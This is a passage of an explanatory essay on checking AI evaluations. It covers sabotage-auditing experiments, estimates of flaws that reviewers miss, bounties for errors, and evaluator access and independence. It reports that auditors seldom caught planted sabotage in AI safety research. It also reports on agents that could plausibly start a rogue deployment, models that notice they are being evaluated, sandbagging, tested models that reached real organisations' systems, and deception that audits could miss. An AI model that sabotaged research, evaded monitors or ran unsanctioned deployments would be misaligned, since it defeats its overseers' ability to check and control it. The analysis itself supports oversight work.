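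The most relevant experiment for outside critics of AI evaluations used AI safety research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one researcher carried out ten new projects honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions containing 33 planted flaws. Twenty-five auditors completed 104 audits, with 90 minutes for each. They had the code, the results, a log of the work and AI assistance, and they could run experiments.

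The auditors had 155 opportunities to identify a flaw. They fully succeeded 27 times (17%), partly succeeded 14 times and missed the flaw 114 times. They were also poor at telling which projects were sabotaged. When an audit of a sabotaged project was compared with an audit of an honest one, the sabotaged project had the higher suspicion rating about 59% of the time (95% interval 37% to 77%), while guessing would give 50%.

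False alarms would make these judgements hard to use. Auditors gave at least a 50% chance of sabotage in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects, but also in 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. If 1% of real projects were sabotaged and these rates stayed the same, about 1.6% of the projects flagged at that threshold would be sabotaged. A reviewer who only wants to repair the research has an easier job, because honest mistakes and sabotage both need fixing.

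Some AI auditors probably did better than people, though the study was too small to be sure. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws without running any experiments. People and models also noticed different things, which is a good reason to use both. Thirteen of the 33 flaws were not fully identified by any person or model.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Shenoy and colleagues knew how many flaws they had missed because they had a list of the flaws. Ordinary reviewers have no such list, but two who search separately can estimate the total number of flaws from how much their findings overlap. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many fish in a second catch are marked.

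Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with six in common. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If that is also the share of all flaws that the second reviewer found, the 10 flaws are half of the total:

total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about four unseen. The estimate is imprecise with numbers this small. A rough 95% interval for the total goes up to about 25, which would mean about nine unseen flaws.

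The calculation assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second is just as likely to find a flaw whether or not the first found it. This assumption usually fails because some flaws are easier for everyone to find. The reviewers' findings then overlap more than independent reviewers' would, and the estimate is too low. For example, suppose there are 40 flaws, 20 easy and 20 hard, and each reviewer has a 55% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. Each reviewer would find about 12, with about six in common, and the formula would give a total of about 24. The reviewers would think they had missed about six flaws when they had missed about 22.

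One sabotaged project, an extreme case, contained six planted flaws. Four of its five auditors fully identified the same flaw, and the fifth partly identified it. The only other success was one auditor's partial identification of a minor flaw. Based on full identifications alone, the formula would have estimated a total of one flaw from any two of the four successful auditors, because each had found only that flaw. Their agreement looked like evidence of a thorough search, although no auditor had fully identified any of the other five flaws.

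The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer checks the statistics and another checks the code, they will have few findings in common even if together they find nearly every flaw. If they have none in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. Reviewers should therefore search the whole evaluation separately before they divide up the work or compare notes. The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case first read it independently, so they could have made this estimate from their initial lists.

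Organisers can gauge the method's error by planting a known number of flaws. If they plant 20 and the overlap between reviewers gives an estimate of only 13, the estimate for natural flaws is probably too low as well.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

A reviewer's score on planted flaws may not show how well they find unintentional ones. Planted errors can be too easy to find if they clash with the surrounding text. Xi, Rao and Payan (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted 713 errors in papers and had to avoid leaving traces that would make them trivial to spot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) warns that an AI reviewer could find the original paper online and compare the two versions. But the flaws in Shenoy and colleagues' study may be harder to find than most honest mistakes, because the saboteur was trying to avoid detection.

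How a flaw was trained into a model can affect whether reviewers find it as much as what the flaw is. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to have the same 14 behaviours using different methods. Averaged across tools, the investigating agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. A company that tested its audit only on the easiest group would badly overestimate how well the audit works on harder models, and nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

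The evidence on naturally occurring flaws doesn't suggest that reviewers do much better than they do in experiments. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. That is lower than the 29% to 33% of major errors that BMJ reviewers caught, though reporting deficiencies are a different kind of problem and reviewers may not have thought all of them worth mentioning.

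Organisers can avoid planting flaws by having people check a sample carefully and then scoring other reviewers against the result. For *ReproBridge* (2026), two people checked 818 outcomes of attempts to reproduce machine learning research. Of the invalid results they identified, the AI auditors Codex and Claude caught 79.5% and 61.5% respectively. This method avoids artificial flaws, but it doesn't penalise reviewers for missing flaws that the careful checkers also missed.

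Any estimate of how many flaws reviewers miss depends heavily on how hard natural flaws are to find compared with planted ones, which is uncertain. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted flaws and also report nine natural ones. If natural flaws are equally easy to find, there are about 9 / 0.6, or 15, in total, and six remain undiscovered. If they are half as easy to find, there are about 30, and 21 remain. A poor score on obvious planted flaws is good evidence that a review is unreliable, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it would catch everything important.

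AI evaluators could get more realistic test material from their own mistakes. After fixing a serious flaw in an evaluation, a developer could give the earlier version to reviewers who hadn't heard about the fix. METR's time horizon code from before its statistical correction would have been a good candidate if METR had kept the error private for a few weeks. Organisers wouldn't have to invent these flaws, and competent people had already missed them. But somebody eventually found each one, so reviewers would probably still do better on them than on flaws that nobody has found yet.

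## Does paying people to find errors work?

The auditors who searched for sabotaged safety research had 90 minutes per project. Checking an AI evaluation thoroughly could take a critic a week, and few people can regularly do a week of skilled work unpaid. Organisers can pay critics a flat fee, offer a bounty for each flaw or hold a prize contest.

For a critic who cares only about money, a search is worth starting if

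p × R > C

A critic makes money on average only if pR > C, where p is the chance that the organiser accepts a report, R is the reward and C is the cost of the critic's time. Forty hours at $75 an hour cost $3,000. With a 20% chance of acceptance, the reward has to be above $3,000 / 0.2, or $15,000.

Critics also think about their careers. An accepted report can bring recognition, but criticising the wrong person can cost a critic a job or a collaborator. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, warned in a 2024 Nature article that people who find errors can be marked out as troublemakers, according to Slashdot's *Pay Researchers To Spot Errors in Published Papers*. With both terms added, the condition is

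p × (R + G) > C + q × L

where G is the value of the recognition, q is the chance of retaliation and L is what retaliation would cost. Suppose recognition is worth $5,000 and the critic sees a 10% chance of losing $20,000. The reward then has to be above $20,000. The fear of retaliation alone adds $10,000 to the price, so an organiser who can protect critics may save more than one who haggles over the reward.

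Someone who has already noticed a flaw needs a much smaller reward than someone who has to look for one. Writing it up might take four hours, and with a 90% chance of acceptance, any reward above about $333 is enough. A small bounty can therefore bring in reports of flaws that people already know about, but it won't make it worthwhile to look for new ones.

Paying a critic a flat $3,000 for a week of work costs the organiser the same on average as offering a $15,000 bounty that the critic has a 20% chance of winning. But the bounty leaves the critic with an 80% chance of earning nothing, and many people can't take that risk. In a 2023 report on bounties for AI safety, the research organisation Rethink Priorities suggests that critics could first propose an issue to explore, and organisers could commit to paying for certain findings. If this raised the critic's chance of winning to 60%, a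 $5,000 bounty would pay the same on average for the week.

Software companies have long paid bounties for security flaws, and these attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money, according to Rethink Priorities. The average participant can therefore expect at most $50, which pays for 40 minutes at $75 an hour. Most participants must be spending little time on the search, expecting to earn much more than average, or hoping for something other than money. But 22 hackers on the bounty platform HackerOne had each earned over $1 million by 2022.

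### Paying reviewers in science

Making errors easy to report doesn't seem to be enough. Ruben Arslan, a psychologist who wanted people to check his work, put an anonymous form on his website, which should have removed most of the fear of retaliation. He recalls in *Bug Bounty Program* that the form brought in one submission. That report led to a published correction, and he then decided to spend half of a fellowship grant on bounties.

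In 2020 Arslan became the judge in a larger trial called the Red Team Challenge. Nicholas Coles and three colleagues volunteered a psychology manuscript they were about to submit to a journal. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) report in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* that 22 people offered to criticise it and that the organisers randomly chose five with different expertise. Each received $200 and had three weeks to review the manuscript, with full access to the materials, data and code. The organisers also promised a donation to charity for every critical error they found.

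The five critics submitted 107 reports. Arslan read them along with the authors' replies and accepted 18 separate issues. He valued major problems at $100 each, minor problems with the code's reproducibility at $20, and those that needed little work at $10, for a total of $660. Of the five major problems, two were unknown limitations of the experiment's key manipulation. The others were a weak power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), a wrongly reported statistical test and missing information about the sample.

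Coles and colleagues admitted the flaws that the critics had found, held the paper back from journals, and began a new study to address some of the problems. They had to collect new data because some of the flaws were in the experiment itself. Lakens and Tiokhin think the study would have been much better if the critics had seen the plan before the experiment was run, which is also the argument for registered reports.

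The fees and donations came to $1,660, or $332 per major error. This was cheap partly because the critics earned less than $17 an hour, based on the average of 12 hours each reported by Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology. The total also excludes the time that Arslan and the authors spent on 107 reports.

In interviews, the critics said that the donations hadn't motivated them much and that they were happy to find errors for decent pay. They may also have liked having permission to criticise. One of them writes in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)* (2020) that people frown on even constructive criticism, especially of published work, so a call for critics with free rein was exciting. This critic knew nothing about psychology but could check the code and some of the statistics.

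Lakens and Tiokhin conclude from the trial only that "it can be done". Such a narrow conclusion seems right, since nobody gave the same manuscript to unpaid reviewers with the same access. The money, the access to data and the explicit request for errors may each have helped, but one manuscript isn't enough to tell their effects apart.

### ERROR and the authors who say no

Elson's own project, ERROR, started in 2024 and pays reviewers to check influential published papers. The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific errors* (2024) gives ERROR's budget as 250,000 Swiss francs from the University of Bern. A reviewer can earn up to 1,000 francs for a review, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 depending on how serious the errors are. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* says the largest bonuses are for errors that lead to a major correction or a retraction. Mistakes in code,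 unsupported conclusions and inaccurate citations all count as errors.

The authors must agree to the review. They receive 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

The project has had more trouble finding willing authors than finding money. By May 2024, it had sent almost 60 invitations and received 13 acceptances. By October, authors had agreed for only 17 of the 134 selected papers. Even at the highest payments, 250,000 francs would cover about 66 reviews, ignoring administration costs.

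The critic's calculation, applied to authors, can explain this. If an author sees a 2% chance of a retraction, and a retraction would cost 50,000 francs in lost grants and prospects, the average loss is 1,000 francs, twice the most that ERROR pays an author. The second 250 francs makes the offer most attractive to authors who are confident in their work, so the papers that ERROR reviews are probably better than average. ERROR also wants to estimate how common errors are, and this sample would probably make them look rarer than they are.

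Other obstacles include lost data, legal limits on sharing, and a shortage of reviewers with the right skills and no conflict of interest. The Publication Plan adds that differences in seniority may put some reviewers off, which is again a problem of retaliation risk.

ERROR posted its first completed review in May 2024, when 12 others were under way. According to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, the reviewer found errors in a 2018 paper, but the journal's editor decided that they did not warrant a correction, which only the journal could issue.

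Elson, Hussey and colleagues say in *ERЯOR* that one of the project's main goals is to estimate whether paid error detection is worth its cost. Besides the running costs, they want to count the cost of leaving a paper unchecked and of later grants that build on a false result. An AI developer would need a similar estimate. Finding a flaw could easily be worth $15,000 if the test decides whether a model is released, but might not be worth $100 if nobody uses the test.

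### GiveWell's prizes

In 2022 GiveWell, which recommends charities according to how much good they do per dollar, held the Change Our Mind contest for criticism of its cost-effectiveness analyses. Each entry had to propose a change that could materially change the result. All 49 qualifying entries won prizes, with two receiving $20,000 each, eight receiving $5,000 and the other 39 receiving $500.

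The payments came to $99,500, or about $2,000 per entry, enough for 27 hours of work at $75 an hour. Entrants couldn't have counted on that much, because GiveWell added prizes after it saw how good the entries were. Even so, paying for every serious entry greatly reduces the risk of earning nothing.

Noah Haber won one of the first prizes for arguing that when an organisation ranks programmes by estimated value, those at the top tend to be there partly because their estimates happen to be too high. Programmes with uncertain estimates benefit most, so they can get money that would do more good elsewhere. GiveWell already knew of the problem but had never fully addressed it. It thought a more systematic approach might be needed, though it wasn't sure about the full probabilistic model Haber recommended. EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* lists a later post on how GiveWell planned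 to handle uncertainty.

Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won the other first prize for criticising GiveWell's analysis of water chlorination. GiveWell expected to adopt some of their suggestions and reject others, and guessed that its estimate for one chlorination programme would change by 5% to 10%. It expected the contest as a whole to move some money between programmes, but probably not to add or remove any recommended charity.

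Criticism that no prize had prompted led to a larger change. In July 2022, before the contest, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that the benefits of treating children for parasitic worms fade over time. GiveWell expected their argument to lower its estimate for deworming by 10% to 30%, and thought the lower estimate would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in funding. It later gave the institute $20,000. This is only one case, and Haber's argument may have mattered more in the end, but it suggests organisations should reward good criticism that arrives outside a contest.

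One of GiveWell's researchers split the entries into 100 separate suggestions and recorded which ones needed more work. Some were for things GiveWell was already doing, because its spreadsheets hadn't made this clear. Several others were criticisms of a confusing calculation about malaria deaths, which GiveWell had fixed internally months earlier without publishing the fix. If it had first published the fix or a list of known problems, those critics could have spent their time on something else.

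### The AI 2027 corrections

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. On its *About Us* page, the group offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the group's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Hundreds of people had reviewed the text of *AI 2027* before publication, though probably few of them checked the code behind it.

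Part of the forecast predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the two models used for this extrapolated METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before.

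In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published a long critique of the model. One objection was to the shape of the superexponential curve. The first doubling took 4.5 months in the central estimate, and each later one took 10% less time. An endless series of doublings then takes a finite time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon within four years, whatever horizon it starts from. Peter Johnson, another critic, similarly said that on this curve even a sloth with an abacus would produce advanced AI within a few years. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* replied that the curve was implemented quickly and never meant for arbitrary starting points.

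Another objection was that the model matched past progress poorly when titotal ran it backwards. The forecasters, who hadn't tried this before publication, traced the problem largely to a bug in how the code calculated the speed-up from AI doing AI research.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Its full account, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), reports that fixing the bug alone pushed back the median arrival date of a superhuman coder by about nine months. Addressing all the problems titotal and Johnson found, along with a few smaller ones the team noticed itself, moved the date from August 2027 to November 2029. These dates come from one of the two models, with the settings of one forecaster, Eli Lifland.

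All four outcomes happened here, including a changed conclusion. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which is a bigger change for a reader who thought 2027 was the most likely date than for one who only thought it was plausible. The team still rejected most of the critique, and had come to think it should have given superexponential growth more weight than its original 45%, which would shorten the forecast again.

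The bounty probably didn't prompt the critique, which titotal had started because the forecast kept spreading. At 40 hours of work, $500 would be $12.50 an hour. The offer may still have helped, since an organisation that has publicly promised to pay for reports of its errors will find it more awkward to ignore them.

The AI Futures Project also decided for itself which corrections deserved money. In June it first replied that the critique would not significantly move its overall median, but it later edited the reply to admit that it might. A payment set in June according to the expected effect would have been too low. For its bets with sceptics, however, the AI Futures Project named outside judges. Diego Basch bet $100 that no superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028, and Guillermo Rauch will decide who won. A bet rewards a critic for a correct prediction, but it can take years to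 settle, which is too late for a decision about releasing a model.

### Bounties for AI models and for their tests

OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 received 1,500 entries describing problems with the chatbot's answers and gave 20 of them $500 each in credits for its models. The expected reward was only $6.67 per entry, or about five minutes' pay at $75 an hour. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, and blamed this mainly on how the company had set up the contest. The researcher would ask future entrants for several examples of one problem instead of a single bad answer.

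Rethink Priorities prefers a different design, in which an independent organisation would define dangerous abilities and pay up to $1 million to anyone who showed that a public model had more of them than professional evaluators had found. A trial might require up to $500,000 and four months of staff time.

This would be a bounty on the evaluation as much as on the model. If the evaluators reported that a model couldn't complete a particular cyberattack and an outsider then got the same model to do it, the evaluators' elicitation was too weak. In its own report, a developer could state that a model solves 10% of a set of tasks and offer to pay anyone who gets the same model above 20% with a stated amount of computing. The rules would have to ban prompts that contain the solutions, and a judge would need to repeat the winning run on new tasks, since a few lucky successes could otherwise win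 the money.

Such a hunt could itself be dangerous. Rethink Priorities warned that members of the public might test dangerous abilities on real systems, without the isolated environments that professionals use. This objection looks serious after the incidents in 2026, when models that professionals were testing got into real organisations' systems. Bounties for wrong answer keys, faulty graders or misleading statistics carry much less of this risk, because critics can find these errors in the code and transcripts. Such errors are also often easier to fix than a model's behaviour.

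The clearest example of a bounty for flaws in an evaluation is the one Humanity's Last Exam ran for errors in its questions. Later checks still found many disputed answers. Bounty hunters look where they expect to find errors quickly, and nobody has to check the rest. An organiser who needs to know that every question is sound should pay people to go through all of them.

Paying for reports can also keep flaws secret, because a company may require that the reports stay private. A critic who would have published a flaw for free then sells it instead, and other users of the test never hear about it. OpenAI had not published the entries to its contest when Rethink Priorities wrote its report, which recommends that organisers publish submissions by default and justify any exceptions.

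### What to pay for

Both the critic and the maker can exploit any of the usual ways to pay:

| Payment | What a critic could do | What a maker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Do little work and report no problems | Rehire only the critics who find little |
| Per error | Split one flaw into several, or report trivial ones | Merge separate flaws, or claim to have known already |
| By severity | Exaggerate the consequences | Grade serious flaws as minor |
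| By effect on the conclusion | Report only errors that push the result one way | Avoid rerunning the analysis |

Paying per error has become riskier now that people can use AI models to write plausible error reports with very little effort. Even when critics wrote their reports without AI, Arslan accepted only 18 issues from 107 reports. If he had spent half an hour on each report and charged $75 an hour, judging would have cost about $4,000, more than twice what the critics and the charity received. Organisers could limit the number of reports per person, or pay only for each critic's five best findings.

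Paying critics according to how their findings affect a test's conclusion can make the test less accurate. Suppose a model scores 50% on a dangerous-capability test with a threshold of 55%. A wrong answer key lowers the score by 8 points and a lenient grader raises it by 8, so the errors cancel out and the score is correct. A critic who reports only the answer key raises the score to a false 58%, above the threshold, and collects the prize for changing the conclusion. The critic may be honest, because someone paid to overturn a result has little reason to keep looking after finding one way to do it. This design also pays nothing for a serious check that does not change the conclusion.

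A flat fee plus a bonus based on the severity of the errors found avoids the worst of these problems. Both the Red Team Challenge and ERROR used this arrangement. The fee pays for a careful search even if there is nothing to find, and the bonus gives the critic a reason to keep looking. Organisers can plant a few flaws to check that a critic has earned the fee. A small standing bounty would also be useful for outsiders who come across a flaw by accident.

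### Who should judge

The maker has to help judge reports, because it knows the tool best and can often explain why an apparent flaw is harmless. But if it is the only judge, it decides whether to pay somebody who has embarrassed it, and it can reject a report and quietly fix the flaw later. Critics who expect this will lower their estimate of p. If they think the chance of acceptance is 10% instead of 20%, the reward for a 40-hour search has to double to $30,000, so a maker that insists on judging alone may get fewer or worse reports.

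GiveWell judged its own contest and still gave a first prize to critics whose suggestions it partly rejected. It seems to have judged fairly, but entrants had to rely on its good reputation. A company whose product launch depends on the result may not have such a reputation.

In the Red Team Challenge, the authors answered each report and Arslan made the final decision. AI developers could copy this by giving the judge the reward money before the search starts and agreeing on what counts as a minor or major error. They should also give the judge a dated list of the flaws they already know about. Without this list, a developer could claim that it had already found a problem, and the critic couldn't check whether that was true. GiveWell could truthfully say this about its malaria calculation.

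Critics' rewards shouldn't depend on the tool's success either. Lakens and Tiokhin decided not to offer their critics co-authorship of the paper, because a critic who raised severe objections might make the paper unpublishable and so lose the reward.

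## How independent must a critic be, and how much access is needed?

A company can influence critics it doesn't pay, because only the company can give them access to its unreleased models and training records. An evaluator who wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A critic who isn't seeking access can write freely, but usually knows only what the company has published.

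FutureHouse and titotal didn't need a contract, because the exam questions and forecasting code they criticised were public. METR, by contrast, learned of the miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey, and of the possible training pressure on Claude's written reasoning, only because Anthropic answered its questions in private.

### The terms METR accepted

METR discloses the main terms of its reviews, so readers can compare them:

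| METR's work | What companies could do before publication | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report (October 2025) | Review the text under a nondisclosure agreement | Changed nothing |
| Review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests (2025) | Review and approve the text under a nondisclosure agreement | Asked for one material edit |
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | Redacted nothing and let METR publish |
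| *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) | Redact their own private information or quietly withdraw | Removed some details |

For the October review, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and would not try to approve the conclusions. Anthropic seems to have kept to this, but an outsider can't enforce an informal understanding.

METR says OpenAI wanted the comparison with an earlier draft of its paper removed because OpenAI considers the content of such drafts confidential. METR also says the edit did not change its conclusions. Keeping everything in a draft confidential may well protect secrets, but it can also hide how a company responded to criticism.

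Anthropic's power to veto the review was potentially much more serious. METR says Anthropic had this power because the two were still piloting the review process. In future, METR wants companies to be able to redact information but not block a review. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, so the veto evidently didn't prevent serious criticism in this case.

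However, readers can't tell from published reviews how often companies use a veto. Suppose evaluators write 100 reviews, 40 of them critical, and companies block half of the critical ones. Readers would see 80 reviews, 25% of them critical, when the true share was 40%. METR's terms with Anthropic offered some protection against this by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people could have asked questions if no review had appeared.

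### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had more control over its next large project. In February and March 2026 it studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which private facts it could disclose, METR wrote a public report on all four.

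METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to shut down. None of the companies had the right to approve this public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

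But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the project without anyone announcing it, so readers can't tell whether four companies started or five. If companies with worrying results are more likely to leave, the ones that remain will make the industry look safer than it is. Announcing the participants at the start would have solved this, although some companies might then have refused to join.

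METR also let the companies redact private information, and mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected such decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

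Leaving out a weak claim is usually good practice, but it creates a bias if the evaluator is stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. Anthropic's survey was biased in a similar way when the company rechecked only the alarming answers. METR doesn't say whether it applied the same standard to both kinds of claim. One reader commented below the post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises is a reason to trust it more.

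*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the relationship more harshly, with evaluators as subordinates who depend on companies for access. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of this view, in which evaluators simply obey companies. But METR's own account confirms that this dependence has some effect on what it publishes.

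### Matching access to the claim

Many evaluators get far less access than METR did. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Testers often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits. These testers can report a dangerous ability if they find one, but their failure to find one is weak evidence that the model has none.

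*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support. Its rough costs and main features are:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, with several versions of a model and limited private information | Differences between written policy and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
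| 2 | Months, with samples of training logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Secret training runs or long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years, with full access to models, training data and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

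The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes the third as very difficult and the fourth as infeasible as of January 2026. Several of its authors work for METR and other organisations that could be paid to do such audits, so they have an interest in more auditing. The levels are still useful because they discourage evaluators from making broad claims based on narrow access. For example, after three weeks with one model, an auditor might honestly write that it showed no sign of being able to help with new cyberattacks, but could not say that the company was safe.

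An audit can be right about a model but misleading about the company that made it. For example, a company might have strong safeguards on its public product while its staff use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. The *Frontier Risk Report* avoided this mistake by looking at internal models.

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that a scenario is fake, is another reason for deeper access. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Researchers needed such access to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

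Access doesn't always help evaluators, though. The investigators in AISI's sandbagging game, for example, distrusted some of their best evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Evaluators also need a method for using their access and enough time to apply it.

Access to staff can be as useful as access to the model. During the October 2025 review, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its checklist, to see whether their accounts matched the company's. Anthropic asked for volunteers in its internal chat, and METR could also contact other employees. This was a good design because the employees couldn't simply repeat the official answers. But METR managed only one interview before publication, which was a very small check on a long list of assumptions.

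*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that if a company refuses access without justification, auditors count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company with something to hide would do better by refusing than by cooperating. The paper also recommends that a third party settle disputes over whether a refusal was justified.

### Conditions for working inside a company

By September 2026 several leading AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work within a company and see much of what its senior staff see. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, responded with an open letter that more than 100 people signed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

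- AI companies don't own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and payment doesn't depend on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report how their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Companies get limited time to redact information, and only for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
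- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators have access equivalent to that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data.

The METR pilots would not have met all of these conditions. A general veto conflicts with full editorial control, and the companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* could redact any private information about themselves for any reason. Even so, METR's experience with the pilots probably helped to show which terms matter.

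The letter also refers to AEF-1, a more detailed standard. Transluce, the evaluation organisation that founded and chairs the Forum, says on its *Governance* page that the Forum published AEF-1 in December 2025. Under AEF-1, evaluators choose their own methods, disclose potential conflicts of interest and complete a checklist. METR used it for the *Frontier Risk Report*.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in October by the law and policy site Just Security, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. The letter's conditions make that question easier to answer for any company, because a reader can check who chooses the evaluators, who can stop them from publishing, and what happens to them after a critical report.

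### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, whose criticism with Berna Devezer preceded the retraction of the Protzko paper, doubts that the Forum's members are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the connections between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the Forum's twelve member organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member organisation, had advised OpenAI on policy and run an AI programme at a charity that funds work on AI risks.

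Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. If an oil company's investors funded the charities that paid for its environmental inspectors, many people would trust the inspectors less. Bak-Coleman accepts that individual evaluators may be honest and may have sold their shares, but objects to the structure and to how the public is likely to see it.

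This is a good reason for scepticism, but it doesn't show which way the evaluators are biased. An investor might prefer a reassuring evaluation, while a charity worried about human extinction from AI might prefer an alarming one. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and takes that risk seriously. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to this movement. A sceptic about AI risk and a sceptic about AI companies could therefore object to the same evaluator for opposite reasons.

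Some people involved with the Forum replied to Bak-Coleman privately and pointed to AEF-1. That prompted a second post, on 3 December. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's 19 pages leave large gaps:

- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It has no specific question about recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers.
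- A company being evaluated can't control the evaluator, but AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from doing so.
- It doesn't deal adequately with relatives, friends and colleagues, or with donors' stakes in AI companies.
- It can't stop an evaluator from worrying about future access.

Two cases illustrate the first gap. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures as the source for the job discussions, so METR seems to have volunteered information that the checklist didn't require. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and later contributed to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. That report's checklist does not list his former job.

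Scientific journals ask authors to disclose relevant interests, which at PNAS means those from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also describes a rule for American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that sells a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. AI evaluators could adopt both rules quickly. Someone with recent experience at OpenAI may know where its tests are weak, so excluding them from the work would be wasteful, but somebody else should decide on the conclusion.

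The example for the second gap is less convincing. In November OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investor with a small share may have no influence on the work.

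The hardest problem is that evaluators depend on the company for future access, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. Disclosing this conflict doesn't solve it, because every evaluator who hopes to be invited back has it. A longer contract would help, since the company couldn't replace an evaluator immediately after a critical report. Having someone other than the company choose the evaluator would help more.

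### Who should choose and pay the evaluators

Companies currently choose most of their own assessors, though government institutes such as AISI also test models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own tests or on assessors they selected. But its proposal for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators addresses a weakness in the contracts METR had to negotiate.

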